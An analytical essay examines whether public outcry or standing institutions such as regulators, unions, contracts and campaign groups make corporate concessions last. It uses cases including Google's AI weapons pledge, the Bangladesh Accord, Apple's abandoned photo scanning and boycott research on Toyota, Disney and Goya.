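# Whether public controversy changes technology companies' policies durably, or only institutional mechanisms do

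## What counts as a durable change, and how the question can be tested

In June 2018, after months of protest among its own staff, Google pledged not to develop artificial intelligence for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). By contrast, the unions that signed a 2013 agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh could take companies to arbitration under it. Two union federations did so against two fashion brands in 2016, and both brands settled and met their obligations, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

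Both commitments followed a public outcry. The unions could take their complaint to a tribunal with power over the brands, while Google's critics could only complain again. Such contrasts have led to a general theory that what a company concedes under pressure lasts only if something permanent backs it, such as a law, a binding contract, a union, a regulator or a campaign group that keeps watching. Sceptics reply that companies also keep promises because breaking them would be embarrassing or would drive staff away, and that observers credit institutions with results that public support would have produced anyway.

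Economists and management scholars call these disputes "private politics". *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks* (Amer and Bonardi, 2023) quotes David Baron's definition, which covers conflicts that the parties resolve "without reliance on the law or government". According to the institutional theory, private politics can start a change, but something else is usually needed to sustain it.

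### The terms

Public controversy means a burst of critical attention to a company, from users, staff, press or politicians, that no permanent body sustains. A boycott that flares up over one news story fits this definition, but a boycott run by a standing organisation, with the staff, money and institutional memory to return to the company years later, goes beyond controversy.

A concession is a change of policy or practice that a company makes in response to pressure, even if it is not the change that anyone asked for. Brayden King of Northwestern University, in *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Businesses Socially Responsible?* (2013), describes companies that responded to attacks over sweatshop labour by giving more money to domestic charities and did little about the factories.

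Some concessions are single acts, and others are promises with no end date. Google made one of each within days in 2018. It confirmed that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, the subject of a staff petition, and then published principles to govern all its future work, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* recounted. Letting a contract lapse costs the company once and leaves nothing to enforce. A promise to stay out of a line of business costs money every year that business would have paid, so each new budget or chief executive gives the company another occasion to drop it. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of research on movements that press governments, similarly distinguishes a one-time symbolic benefit, meant mainly to reassure an audience, from a benefit that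 continues until somebody acts to stop it.

A change is durable if it is still in force, both in the written policy and in practice, after public attention has faded and the company has come under pressure to drop it. Lasting a long time is not enough, because a company can promise to stay out of a market it never wanted to enter and keep that promise for decades. A promise is tested when a rival takes the business the company gave up, a new government wants the product, or the company runs short of money.

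The phrase "in text and in practice" is needed because a company's stated policy can differ from what it does, a gap that scholars of organisations call decoupling. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them, and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without intent. An outsider who judges a promise by the sincerity of the person announcing it will therefore miss many of the failures.

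The opposite could also happen, with a company deleting a pledge but behaving as before because the business was never attractive or because its engineers refuse the work. A company can also carry out a policy fully without the policy achieving anything. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this gap between means and ends from the more familiar gap between policy and practice. A gap between means and ends results from a flaw in what the critics asked for or what the company offered, and is little evidence of whether the change is durable.

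### Who can enforce a promise

An institutional mechanism is a standing rule or body that can detect a broken commitment and impose a cost for it, whether or not the public is watching. It needs both powers. An inspector who can only write reports depends on newspapers to do the punishing, and a court with large powers is no use if nobody outside the company can find out what happened. The mechanisms differ most in who gets to set them going:

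- A regulator, meaning a public agency with its own staff and legal powers. Amenta and colleagues give the American equal-employment laws as an example. These laws outlawed a set of practices and also created a bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which gave the civil rights movement resources and legitimacy that it had lacked. A regulator's energy varies with the government that funds it.
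- A private litigant, meaning anyone whom the law allows to sue. The equal-employment laws provided legal remedies as well as a bureau, so a movement with an unfriendly agency could still go to court. Somebody has to learn of the breach first, and pay the lawyers.
- An arbitrator under a contract, whose authority comes from the parties' own agreement. A contract reaches companies that no single country's law covers, but it binds only those who sign and only for its term. IndustriALL, one of the two federations in the Bangladesh arbitrations, reported in 2026 that four brands sourcing in Pakistan did not intend to sign the renewed agreement there.
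- A union. Its members are inside the workplace and see for themselves whether the company does as it promised, and they can withhold their labour. The Scholars Strategy Network, which published King's brief, points to work by Mark Anner on why corporate-responsibility campaigns have enforced basic labour standards less well than workers' own organisations.
- The company's own board or charter. Directors have the best access to information of anyone on this list. They may also be the people who gain from breaking the promise, and a policy that management wrote, management can usually rewrite. When Google published its 2018 principles, CBS News noted that chief executive Sundar Pichai did not specify how the company would be accountable for conforming to them.
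- A standing campaign group, which has no legal power over the company and whose penalty is mostly more bad publicity.

Campaign groups are hard to classify as either controversy or institutional mechanism. They sanction companies through public attention, which an institutional mechanism is supposed to do without, but they also remember what companies promised and check whether they did it, which a passing controversy does not. King doubts that most groups manage the checking. In the 2013 brief he warns that activists who become skilled at winning media coverage let their monitoring on the ground decline, and that companies learn they can get away with superficial commitments. In his lecture slides, King (2021) goes further, arguing that activist groups have limited ability to monitor and that movements need a third party, perhaps the state (he adds a question mark), to regulate and enforce.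 But he also told Kellogg Insight that companies that make a commitment and do nothing about it become more of a focus for movements, which means that someone is keeping track at least some of the time.

Whether campaign groups count as institutions or as public pressure can decide the argument. Suppose a company keeps an expensive promise for ten years because the same twelve campaigners write to it every spring. The case supports the institutional theory if the campaigners count as an institution, but is evidence against it if they count as public pressure. It is sensible to count a group as an institutional mechanism only if it can check compliance and go back to the company without waiting for press attention, and to keep such cases separate from those in which somebody had legal power.

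### Five facts for every case

To compare a dispute over factories with a dispute over software, one needs the same information about each.

1. What did the critics demand? The record should use their words from the time. The sociologist William Gamson judged movements by whether they mainly achieved their goals, and Amenta and colleagues explain what goes wrong with that standard: a group with far-reaching aims can fail by it and still win a great deal. The reverse problem is a company that grants a trivial demand in full.
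2. What did the company concede? This covers the wording, the date, and whether it was an act or a continuing promise. Escape clauses belong here too, since a company that later uses one has not, strictly, broken its word.
3. How long did it last? Text and practice need separate answers. For a promise still in force the honest entry is "at least" so many years.
4. What ended it, or what kept it going once it had become costly?
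5. Who could enforce it, on the day the company made it?

The date in the fifth question guards against a circular argument. Without it, anyone who already knows how a promise turned out can credit some background institution if the promise lasted, or call the institution too weak if it failed, so no outcome could count against the theory. If an enforcer arrived later, say through a new law, that is a separate event with its own date, which allows a comparison of the same company before and after.

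A company's practice is much harder to observe than the text of its policies. A researcher can compare two versions of a policy in an afternoon, but finding out what the company did usually takes an inspector, a lawsuit or an employee who talks. Breaches are therefore more likely to come to light when a promise has an enforcer, and an unmonitored promise may look well kept only because nobody has checked.

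### Why famous cases cannot settle it

Earl (2000), in *Methods, Movements and Outcomes*, argues that researchers who study a movement's effects outside the movement itself must define the outcome and defend the claim that the movement caused it. Careful definitions help with the outcome, but the causal claim is harder to defend, and adding more well-known disputes to a study does not make it easier.

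Activists do not pick targets at random. Amer and Bonardi write that campaigners against sweatshops in the 1990s went after Nike because it led its industry, although many of its competitors also relied on sweatshops. King writes that journalists prefer large, prestigious companies, which may not be the worst offenders, and that companies susceptible to reputational threats are the most likely to give in. He reports that about a quarter of boycotts that get some national media attention lead to some public concession. That figure excludes boycotts without national coverage, and it counts the concessions companies announced without measuring how long they kept to them. Because targeting is selective, *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) treats the choice of target and the target's response as parts of one problem.

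Press coverage also distorts the record of failures, because reporters cover a company that abandons a well-known promise but not one that quietly keeps its promise for fifteen years. Cases taken from the news will probably overstate both how readily companies give in to public pressure and how often they later reverse their concessions.

Another problem is confounding, where a third factor produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Institutions tend to arise where support for a cause is already strong, because that support helps pass laws and fill unions. Strong support may also make companies keep promises. An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose companies make 200 promises, half where support is strong and half where it is weak. Suppose also that 80 percent last under strong support and 30 percent under weak support, and that institutions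 make no difference. If institutions arise in 80 of the 100 strongly supported cases and 20 of the others, 70 of the 100 promises with an institution will last (64 plus 6), compared with 40 of the 100 without one (16 plus 24). Anyone comparing only these two groups would see a gap of 30 percentage points and wrongly attribute it to institutions.

Selection can bias the comparison in either direction. Critics may insist on binding contracts with the companies they trust least, which would make institutional mechanisms look weaker than they are because they would be applied to the promises most likely to fail. But if the companies that sign binding contracts already meant to comply, the contracts would get credit for changes that would have lasted without them.

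The underlying problem is that nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done. For movements that target the state, Amenta and colleagues set the standard that establishing an impact means showing that the benefit would not have appeared without the movement. Explaining a durable change requires two such tests, one of whether the company would have changed without the controversy and one of whether the change would have lasted without the institution.

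Comparing companies that came under attack with companies that did not can understate what the pressure achieved, because companies that escape attack may respond to it too. In Amer and Bonardi's study of the 350 largest British firms by market value, firms improved their environmental performance after activists attacked others in the same industry. Better conduct softens the damage of a future attack, but it also makes a firm more visible and so a more attractive target. In the study, only firms in the middle of their industry's range responded by investing in advance.

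### What better evidence looks like

Researchers can improve the test by choosing cases without regard to fame, as Gamson did when he drew a random sample of American movement organisations. They can also match companies that faced the same pressure but differed in who could enforce the result. Historical research can also trace how a decision was made. For legislation, Amenta and colleagues ask for evidence that challengers changed leaders' plans, the content of proposals, key votes, or the speed or nature of implementation. For a company, the equivalent evidence would be board papers and internal messages, which outsiders rarely see unless a court orders their release.

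With enough cases, one can also measure the yearly risk that a promise breaks. Amenta and colleagues list hazard-rate models among the tools for outcomes that either happen or do not, and a broken promise is such an outcome. The risk for each year is the number of promises broken that year divided by the number still in force at its start. Unbroken promises count for every year they have lasted, so the estimate doesn't require guessing how they will end. At a steady risk of 10 percent a year, about 48 of 100 promises would be left after seven years; at 3 percent, about 81 would. A single promise that lasted seven years is consistent with either rate, so one company's good record or reversal is weak evidence of how durable such promises are in general.

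A single case could refute the strict theory that only institutional mechanisms make concessions last. It would take one company that kept a costly promise for years after attention had gone, with nobody able to enforce it. Many such cases would still be compatible with the milder claim that an enforcer lowers the yearly risk of a promise being broken. That claim would be weakened if, at equal levels of public support, promises with enforcers broke about as often as promises without them. Even a positive answer would probably be conditional. Amenta and colleagues counted 50 positive effects of movements on politics in recent research, and 47 of them varied in size with some other factor, most often which party held power.

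## Why public pressure fades and what an institution adds

If an enforcer lowers the yearly risk that a company breaks a promise, it is probably because enforcement can stay strong after outrage fades. Outrage can fade because companies learn to discount it, the public tires of the subject, or no single person has enough at stake to keep checking. Each explanation comes from a different body of research.

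### Protest as a signal

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2017) observes in *Twitter and Tear Gas* that a movement's size does not explain its success. The movement against the Iraq war in 2002 and 2003 was large, but President George W. Bush could treat it as a kind of focus group. Richard Nixon won re-election in a landslide in 1972 after years of mass protests against the Vietnam War. At most about 10 percent of the population took part even in Iran's 1979 revolution, one of the largest of modern times. Crowds seldom overpower a modern state, so most of their influence has to come from what the people in power infer from them.

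She argues that officials treat a protest as evidence of its organisers' capacity. People who can organise a big march can probably also organise a strike or unseat a politician, and officials respond to that possibility more than to the march. She compares protests to gazelles leaping high on the spot when predators may be near. Leaping makes a gazelle conspicuous, but it takes the same muscles as running, so a lion does better to chase another one. The signal is reliable because a weak gazelle cannot leap that high, and it would stop being reliable if gazelles could attach springs to their hooves.

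Online tools have made large protests easier to organise. In an interview for On the Media's *The Power of a Protest*, Tufekci said that "the easier a protest is to do, the less power it signals." She said the 1963 March on Washington came after ten years of movement building and took six months of intense planning. The first Women's March, in 2017, went from a Facebook post to a large national protest in a few months. A crowd of a given size is therefore weaker evidence of organisation than it used to be.

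The targets of public pressure learn to discount tactics that have become easy. She told On the Media that a hundred calls in a day once alarmed a member of Congress, but congressional staff stopped caring about calls after apps began placing them at the press of a button. They still cared how many people came to a town hall. A technology company can presumably make the same distinction between a hashtag, which takes little effort, and a cancelled subscription or a resignation.

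One of Tufekci's own cases complicates her argument. In 2012 Congress was considering SOPA/PIPA, a bill that would have forced internet companies to block sites suspected of enabling copyright infringement. Google and Tumblr offered visitors a free call to their representative, thousands of people accepted, and almost every member who had supported the bill changed sides. The protest succeeded even though taking part required very little effort. Tufekci explains that the calls signalled the power of the companies behind them, and predicts that congressional staff will find the next such campaign less frightening. She may be right, but her explanation carries the same risk of circularity as the institutional theory, since anyone who already knows that a low-effort protest succeeded can look for a powerful backer behind it.

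### What organising leaves behind

Even if officials took protests at face value, a movement that formed in a week would lack skills and relationships it needs later. Organisers used to have to hold meetings, settle quarrels and arrange transport. During the Montgomery bus boycott in Alabama, thousands of people had to find another way to work for a year. This tedious work taught people to trust each other and make decisions together. Tufekci calls such gains "network internalities" and argues that movements without them suffer a "tactical freeze", in which they repeat the action that first brought them together because they have no accepted way to choose another.

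Her main example is Tahrir Square in Cairo, where protesters demanded in 2011 that President Hosni Mubarak resign. During the protests, the government invited Wael Ghonim, who had founded the Facebook page that helped start them, to the presidential palace. He had no authority over the crowd, so he could not make concessions. When the army announced after eighteen days that Mubarak had gone and its own council would rule, the protesters had no way to negotiate with the council or even to deliberate among themselves, and most went home within days. Having no leader also helped the protesters, since the regime could not end the protest by bribing or killing one person. But the American civil rights movement, which had leaders whose decisions people would follow, changed tactics between 1955 and 1964, moving from a bus boycott to sit-ins, freedom rides and community-wide campaigns.

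The lack of a negotiator also matters in disputes with companies. David Baron, the economist who defined private politics, models such disputes as bargaining in which an activist group threatens to harm a company and offers to relent if the company changes. A leaderless crowd can carry out the threat, but nobody in it can promise that the attacks will stop. A company therefore has less reason to offer the crowd a major concession, and whatever it does offer is likely to be an announcement in its own words, because nobody can sign a contract on the crowd's behalf.

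Tufekci divides the capacities that protests can signal into three. She developed them for movements facing governments, but each has a counterpart in disputes with companies:

- Narrative capacity is the ability to win attention for a cause on the movement's own terms and have others accept it as legitimate. Against a company, this means making its conduct embarrassing.
- Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt business as usual and to bear the costs of doing so. Strikes and boycotts belong here.
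- Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to threaten politicians with defeat or to force changes in institutions, from inside or outside. The corporate equivalents would include winning shareholder votes, changing the board, and getting a law passed.

These capacities can develop separately. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against inequality, spread to almost a thousand cities and put its slogan about the 99 percent into general use. It also got people discussing tax reforms, but none of these led to substantive policy changes in the next four years. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that began in 2009 after a television commentator's rant went viral, also organised online and had no official leaders. But its members studied committee procedure, challenged incumbents in primaries and tracked the votes of the representatives they elected, and up to sixty members of the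 House joined a Tea Party caucus. So organising online does not prevent a movement from building institutional capacity. Money may explain part of the difference, since Tea Party supporters were wealthier than average and had help from rich donors, but Occupy's activists also distrusted elections on principle, and many opposed creating any body that could make decisions.

Tufekci interviewed hundreds of participants in the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul and analysed a survey of more than a thousand people who had been in Tahrir Square. This is good evidence of how protesters made decisions but weaker evidence of what causes protests to fail, because she chose movements that had already become prominent. She also warns against calling these movements failures. In a 2022 New York Times essay, which New Savanna's *Protest isn't enough [social media facilitates protest without grass-roots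 building]* (2022) quotes at length, she writes that a big march used to be the culmination of long organising and is now closer to a beginning, from which a movement may or may not build lasting power. According to Schneier on Security's *Book Review*, her book likewise says that online-era protests are different, not necessarily less effective. Her later columns were gloomier. Chief Organizer's *Have Mass Protests Lost Their Power?* (2024) responds to one that described protesters as "outmaneuvered", and says she may be right about the present but for the wrong reasons.

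The reviewer in Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* objects that the book dwells on rallies and occupations because they are easy to see, while strikes, boycotts and other forms of non-cooperation attract less notice and can be more powerful. This criticism matters more for companies because the effect of a march past headquarters depends on what executives infer from it, whereas a strike costs the company money directly.

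### How the public loses interest

Attention also fades for reasons unrelated to how protesters organise. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. An extract in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) sets out its five stages. In the first, experts worry about a problem that few others notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the harm. In the fourth, some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored by the subject, and a newer issue replaces it. In the fifth, the problem regains attention only occasionally.

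Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, often less than 15 percent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. Many complaints about technology companies fit this description well. For example, a privacy breach may badly harm a small share of users while most others keep enjoying a free service.

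Public attention needs excitement, as news coverage shows. A year after the first women's march, between 1.6 and 2.5 million people joined marches across the United States, but the main Sunday political programmes hardly mentioned them. The only significant discussion lasted 20 seconds, according to a count reported by On the Media. Tufekci found that major newspapers mentioned pepper spray about twice as often as inequality in their coverage of Occupy's first two weeks. A company that concedes makes a duller story than one that refuses, so conceding can itself speed the loss of attention.

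Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the people affected by a company's policies stop monitoring them once press coverage ends. When everyone in a large group benefits from a result whether or not they helped achieve it, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a change in a company's privacy policy would cost each of 20 million users $5 and earn the company $25 million. Together the users would lose $100 million, four times what the company would gain, but it would not make sense for any of them to spend a weekend reading the policy to save $5, while the company can pay a department to work on it. Olson argued that large groups usually organise only when members get a separate benefit for taking part, or when somebody can compel them to contribute.

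Online tools partly solve Olson's problem by making it so easy to join a protest that even a slight personal interest, or mere irritation, is enough motivation. They have done much less to make it easier to check a company's conduct three years later, which is still slow, specialised work that attracts no audience. Institutions have ways to pay for that work. A union collects dues and a regulator spends taxes, while a law that fixes damages for each victim can make it worth a lawyer's time to look for breaches.

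### Whether institutions outlast attention

Downs argued that the agencies and programmes governments create at the height of public interest "almost always persist" after attention has moved elsewhere. People who cite him on the fickleness of the public often leave this out. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration had set up to fight poverty and which still existed in 1972, with far less money than its task required. But Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, survived in other departments.

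*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tests the general claim on 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. It counts each time the government created, abolished or replaced an organisation, and sorts these changes by policy area. Most areas had a clear peak decade. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, including defence, welfare and transport, activity fell after the peak decade but still averaged 66 percent more than before it. Housing looks like an exception, with 16 changes from 1933 to 1939 and an average of about 16 a decade after its peak in the 1940s.

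Institutions in this record often survived by changing form. Replacements made up 38 percent of the institutional changes in commerce in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76 percent in the 1940s. The study counts reorganisations, including abolitions, so it shows that governments remained active in a field but not that any agency stayed vigilant. It also covers government bodies, which have legal backing that a company's ethics board lacks.

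Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs had left the timing of the government's response unclear. The timing matters a great deal. If, before anyone has acted, the public realises what solving the problem would take, the concern may disappear and leave nothing behind. If the realisation comes after a law has created an agency, the agency will still be there when interest fades, with staff and clients who will defend it. Campaigners who want an enforcer therefore have the best chance of getting one early, while people still think the problem is easy to solve.

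### A simple model

A small model can combine these ideas. It is an illustration with invented numbers, meant to show which quantities matter.

Suppose a company has made a concession and reconsiders it from time to time. Let k be what it would save each year by reversing, p the chance that somebody notices the reversal and punishes it, and L the yearly loss if that happens. The company keeps the concession as long as

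k ≤ p·L

Suppose also that p starts at p0 and halves every h years as attention fades. After t years it equals p0·2^(−t/h). Setting p·L equal to k and solving for t gives the moment of reversal:

t = h·log2(p0·L/k)

If L is $500 million, p0 is 0.4, k is $25 million and h is half a year, the company would at first expect to lose $200 million a year by reversing (0.4 times $500 million), eight times the $25 million it would save. The expected loss halves every six months, so it falls to $25 million after 1.5 years, and the company then reverses.

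An institution could hold p, the probability that a reversal is punished, at 0.1. At the height of the controversy, the public was four times as likely as the institution to punish a reversal, but after a year the two are equally likely to do so, and the public's likelihood keeps falling. The institution keeps the expected loss at $50 million a year, so the concession survives unless reversal would save more than that.

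Because the formula contains a logarithm, a louder outcry adds little delay. Doubling L to $1 billion postpones the reversal by six months, or one half-life, while doubling the half-life postpones it by a year and a half. With these numbers, campaigners gain more by sustaining modest attention than by making the original scandal twice as damaging.

However, the saving may grow. If the forgone business doubles in value every year, the unprotected concession lasts one year instead of 1.5. The institution also fails to hold the company after one year, because the saving has reached $50 million by then. In a fast-growing market, an enforcer needs a penalty that grows with the business.

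Attention may also never fall to zero. Downs thought that problems that had been through the cycle kept a higher average level of public concern than those the public had not yet discovered. If p never drops below 0.02, reversing a concession always carries an expected loss of at least $10 million a year, so any concession that costs less than that lasts indefinitely without an enforcer. The model therefore predicts that only expensive concessions need institutions to survive.

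This model leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that some people in the company believe in the promise. Outsiders can rarely measure k, p or L, and it is easy to choose values afterwards that fit any outcome. Google's pledge on weapons, for instance, lasted six years and eight months. With the starting figures above, that would imply a half-life of about 2.2 years, but attention could also have faded quickly, with military work not worth much to Google until later.

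### Two technology cases

In August 2021 Apple announced that, as customers uploaded photographs to iCloud, it would check them against a database of known child-abuse images. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could force Apple to look for other material in the same way. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Apple has not revived the plan, though no court, regulator or contract prevented it from doing so.

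The model explains this mainly through k. Apple did not sell the scanning to anyone, so it gave up no revenue by leaving it out. When it dropped the plan, it also announced stronger encryption for iCloud, which reviving the scanning would have undercut. A revival would also have been unusually easy to detect, because independent researchers routinely take Apple's software apart. Child-safety campaigners kept pressing Apple to do more about abuse images, which could have made reversal attractive. Still, the case is a counterexample only to the strictest version of the institutional theory, because the concession lasted when Apple had little money to make by breaking it.

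User protests brought OpenAI's GPT-4o back to ChatGPT only temporarily. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

A fall in L, the damage that GPT-4o's remaining devotees could do, explains that sequence better than fading attention does. L had probably fallen because most customers had moved to newer models while OpenAI still had to pay to run the old one. The chance of detection had not fallen, since the devotees noticed the retirement at once and protested again. OpenAI had also never promised to keep GPT-4o permanently. An institution could have changed the outcome only if users had had a right to continued service, for example under a contract with a minimum term.

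Neither case tests the decay of p, the part of the model that matters most to the institutional theory. A proper test would need a concession that stayed equally expensive to keep and benefited the same number of people, while fewer people watched over time.

### What controversy can do

Political scientists more often treat controversy as the way institutions come about than as a weak substitute for them. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. He called this brief opportunity a policy window and thought it favoured people who already had a proposal ready. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied sudden events, such as earthquakes and oil spills, that focus attention on a problem. He found that their effect on policy depended partly on whether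 an organised community already existed to make use of them.

Tufekci describes a case in which public pressure led to a lasting change in the law. In June 2015 a racist gunman who had posed with the Confederate flag killed nine people in a Black church in South Carolina, where state law required that flag to fly on the state house grounds. While legislators debated, the activist Bree Newsome climbed the pole and took it down, and pictures of her spread across the country. The authorities arrested her, but within days the legislature voted to change the law and remove the flag permanently. The controversy put pressure on legislators, and the new law kept the flag down without further protest. ACT UP, which campaigned over AIDS, similarly used stunts to gain attention and then lobbied officials, and it forced changes in how the United States tests medicines and brings them to market.

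An institution's opponents can use the same openings. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe long periods of stability in American policy broken by bursts of change, in which governments create some programmes and end others. If a crisis allows a law to pass, its opponents may be able to use a later crisis to repeal it.

Controversy may also change what people regard as normal, so that reversing a policy could hurt a company long after the original dispute. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed about a decade of American polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had held up. A later article in Resources argues that a healthy environment had become a settled issue, which helps explain why Republicans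 in Congress retreated from an environmental agenda that most Americans saw as extreme. In the model, such a norm would keep p or L from falling very far, even without an enforcer.

This is a serious objection, but the environment is a poor case for separating norms from institutions. Peters and Hogwood counted 33 federal changes in environmental organisation, all in the 1960s or later and two-thirds of them between 1970 and mid-1982. Public support and environmental agencies grew at the same time, and each may have sustained the other. Opinion can also move quickly without much institutional help. In one poll, the share of young Americans who thought the police unfair to Black people rose from 42 to 63 percent after the killing of the teenager Trayvon Martin in 2012. But pollsters asked while the subject was still prominent, so the poll cannot show that the change lasted.

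### How institutions fail

Institutions can also lose force. A legislature can repeal a law, which cuts p from 0.1 to zero in a day. A regulator can also come to share the outlook of the industry it supervises, often because it deals with the companies every week and rarely hears from the public. Economists call this capture, and it follows from Olson's argument, since the companies' interests are concentrated and the public's are spread thin. In the model, capture can matter even if the regulator is not corrupt. If its vigilance falls by half, p drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and the expected penalty is $25 million, which equals the saving from reversal.

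In a 1977 article, "Institutionalized Organizations", John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt departments and procedures because the people around them expect such things, and gain legitimacy from having them whether or not they improve the work. When the formal rules get in the way of daily business, managers let daily work depart from the rules and discourage close inspection. This is the decoupling described in the first section, and Meyer and Rowan's account implies that demands for visible structures can encourage it.

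Suppose the institution in the model has a 0.1 chance of catching a change in the company's written policy, but only a 0.02 chance of catching a breach in practice. Rewriting the policy would carry an expected loss of $50 million, and ignoring it would carry one of $10 million. If ignoring the policy saves the full $25 million, the company does best to leave the text alone and quietly break the promise. An outsider who compared only the written versions would wrongly conclude that the policy had lasted.

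That possibility is a reason to be cautious about the internal committees and officers that companies often set up after protests. They may give critics a permanent ally with access to the facts, or they may be the kind of structure that Meyer and Rowan described.

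## What studies of boycotts and protests against companies measure

Companies that create committees and policies after protests leave a public record, so researchers can check how often this happens and what follows. The scholars who have done most of this work began by asking the narrower question of why some boycotted companies give in. Brayden King took part in most of these studies, including the source of the earlier figure that about a quarter of nationally reported boycotts win a concession.

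### What counts as a concession

That figure goes back to King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which covered American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. For King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), research assistants searched five national newspapers over the same years for articles containing the word "boycott". They found 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies. Some boycotts had several targets, so King could analyse 177 pairs of a boycott and a company. Religious grievances were the most common, at 23 percent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 percent and the environment at 11 percent.

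King recorded a concession if, within six months, the company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. A promise made in the second month and broken in the eighth therefore counts as a concession, but a change in practice that the company never announced does not.

Two of his cases show how broad the category is. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which settled that complaint, but it also announced that it would raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35 percent, which it could later have reversed. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives, and ended the boycott when Disney said it would promote eight Latinos to top positions. That promise doesn't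 show whether Disney was still promoting Latino executives five years later.

King concluded in 2008 that boycotts are more likely to succeed when they attract a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation and sales have already suffered. Media attention and a damaged reputation help explain why companies give in, but both can fade after a company makes a promise.

### Damage to the share price and damage to the image

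King distinguishes two ways a boycott can hurt a company. Market disruption makes it harder for the company to earn or use money. Mediated disruption works through third parties, mainly journalists, who pass the activists' accusations on to people whose opinion the company cares about.

He used share prices to measure market disruption. From the 239 trading days before each boycott, he estimated how a company's shares usually moved with the market. He then compared the actual return over the day of the announcement and the day after with the return this relationship predicted. On average, the shares did about 0.46 percent worse than expected. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $46 million in market value, although investors may be wrong about what the boycott will cost.

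King and Soule's *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), an earlier study of protests, found effects of a similar size. It used New York Times reports of protests against companies between 1962 and 1990, and found that stock prices fell by an average of between 0.4 and 1 percent, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *To the Ramparts!* (2007). Prices fell more when protests received more coverage. The number of protesters made no difference, as BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reported, and neither did whether they chose a boycott or another form of protest. Like the officials in Tufekci's account, investors apparently do not judge the threat by the size of the crowd.

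King measured mediated disruption by counting newspaper articles about a boycott after the first reports of it, for up to six months or until the company conceded. Boycotts averaged 0.59 articles across all five newspapers, and none got more than six. Sustained national coverage was rare even among these boycotts, which were all prominent enough to make the national press.

The initial fall in the share price depended on the target and hardly at all on who organised the boycott. Larger companies lost more, and companies near the top of Fortune magazine's list of most admired firms lost less. Follow-up coverage depended on both the target and the organiser. Boycotts led by large organisations received more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those led by informal groups, and boycotts led by small organisations received nearly four times as much. Celebrity support multiplied coverage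 by about 3.9. A standing organisation can therefore slow the loss of attention described in the previous section, even if it cannot enforce anything.

King argues that the two kinds of damage reinforce each other. Each earlier article deepened the fall in share price after a new one by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. He also argues that coverage explains why falling share prices seem to lead to concessions, because the effect of the share price stops being statistically significant once coverage is in the model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate is 0.10 with or without coverage and only its statistical significance changes. Journalists may also write more about boycotts that look likely to win, in which case coverage would partly reflect a boycott's chances of success.

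### Goya's three weeks

Share prices measure customers' behavior only indirectly. For Goya, an American company that sells Latin food, researchers could look at purchases. In July 2020 its chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more.

Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu matched county election results to shopping records for 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023) describes the results. Goya's sales rose by 22 percent, after allowing for prices, holidays, the season and the pandemic, and by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. In the first two weeks of the boycott, 16.9 percent of Goya buyers had never bought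 its products before. After three weeks the researchers could detect no increase. A 22 percent rise for three weeks equals about 1.3 percent of a year's sales.

The buycott affected Goya's sales more than the boycott did, though people who followed the dispute in the news would have expected the opposite. Media outlets ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, and only 18 of them mentioned the buycott. One reason the buycott had more effect is that only about 7 percent of American households bought Goya regularly and so had purchases to give up, while any shopper could join the buycott by buying a can of beans.

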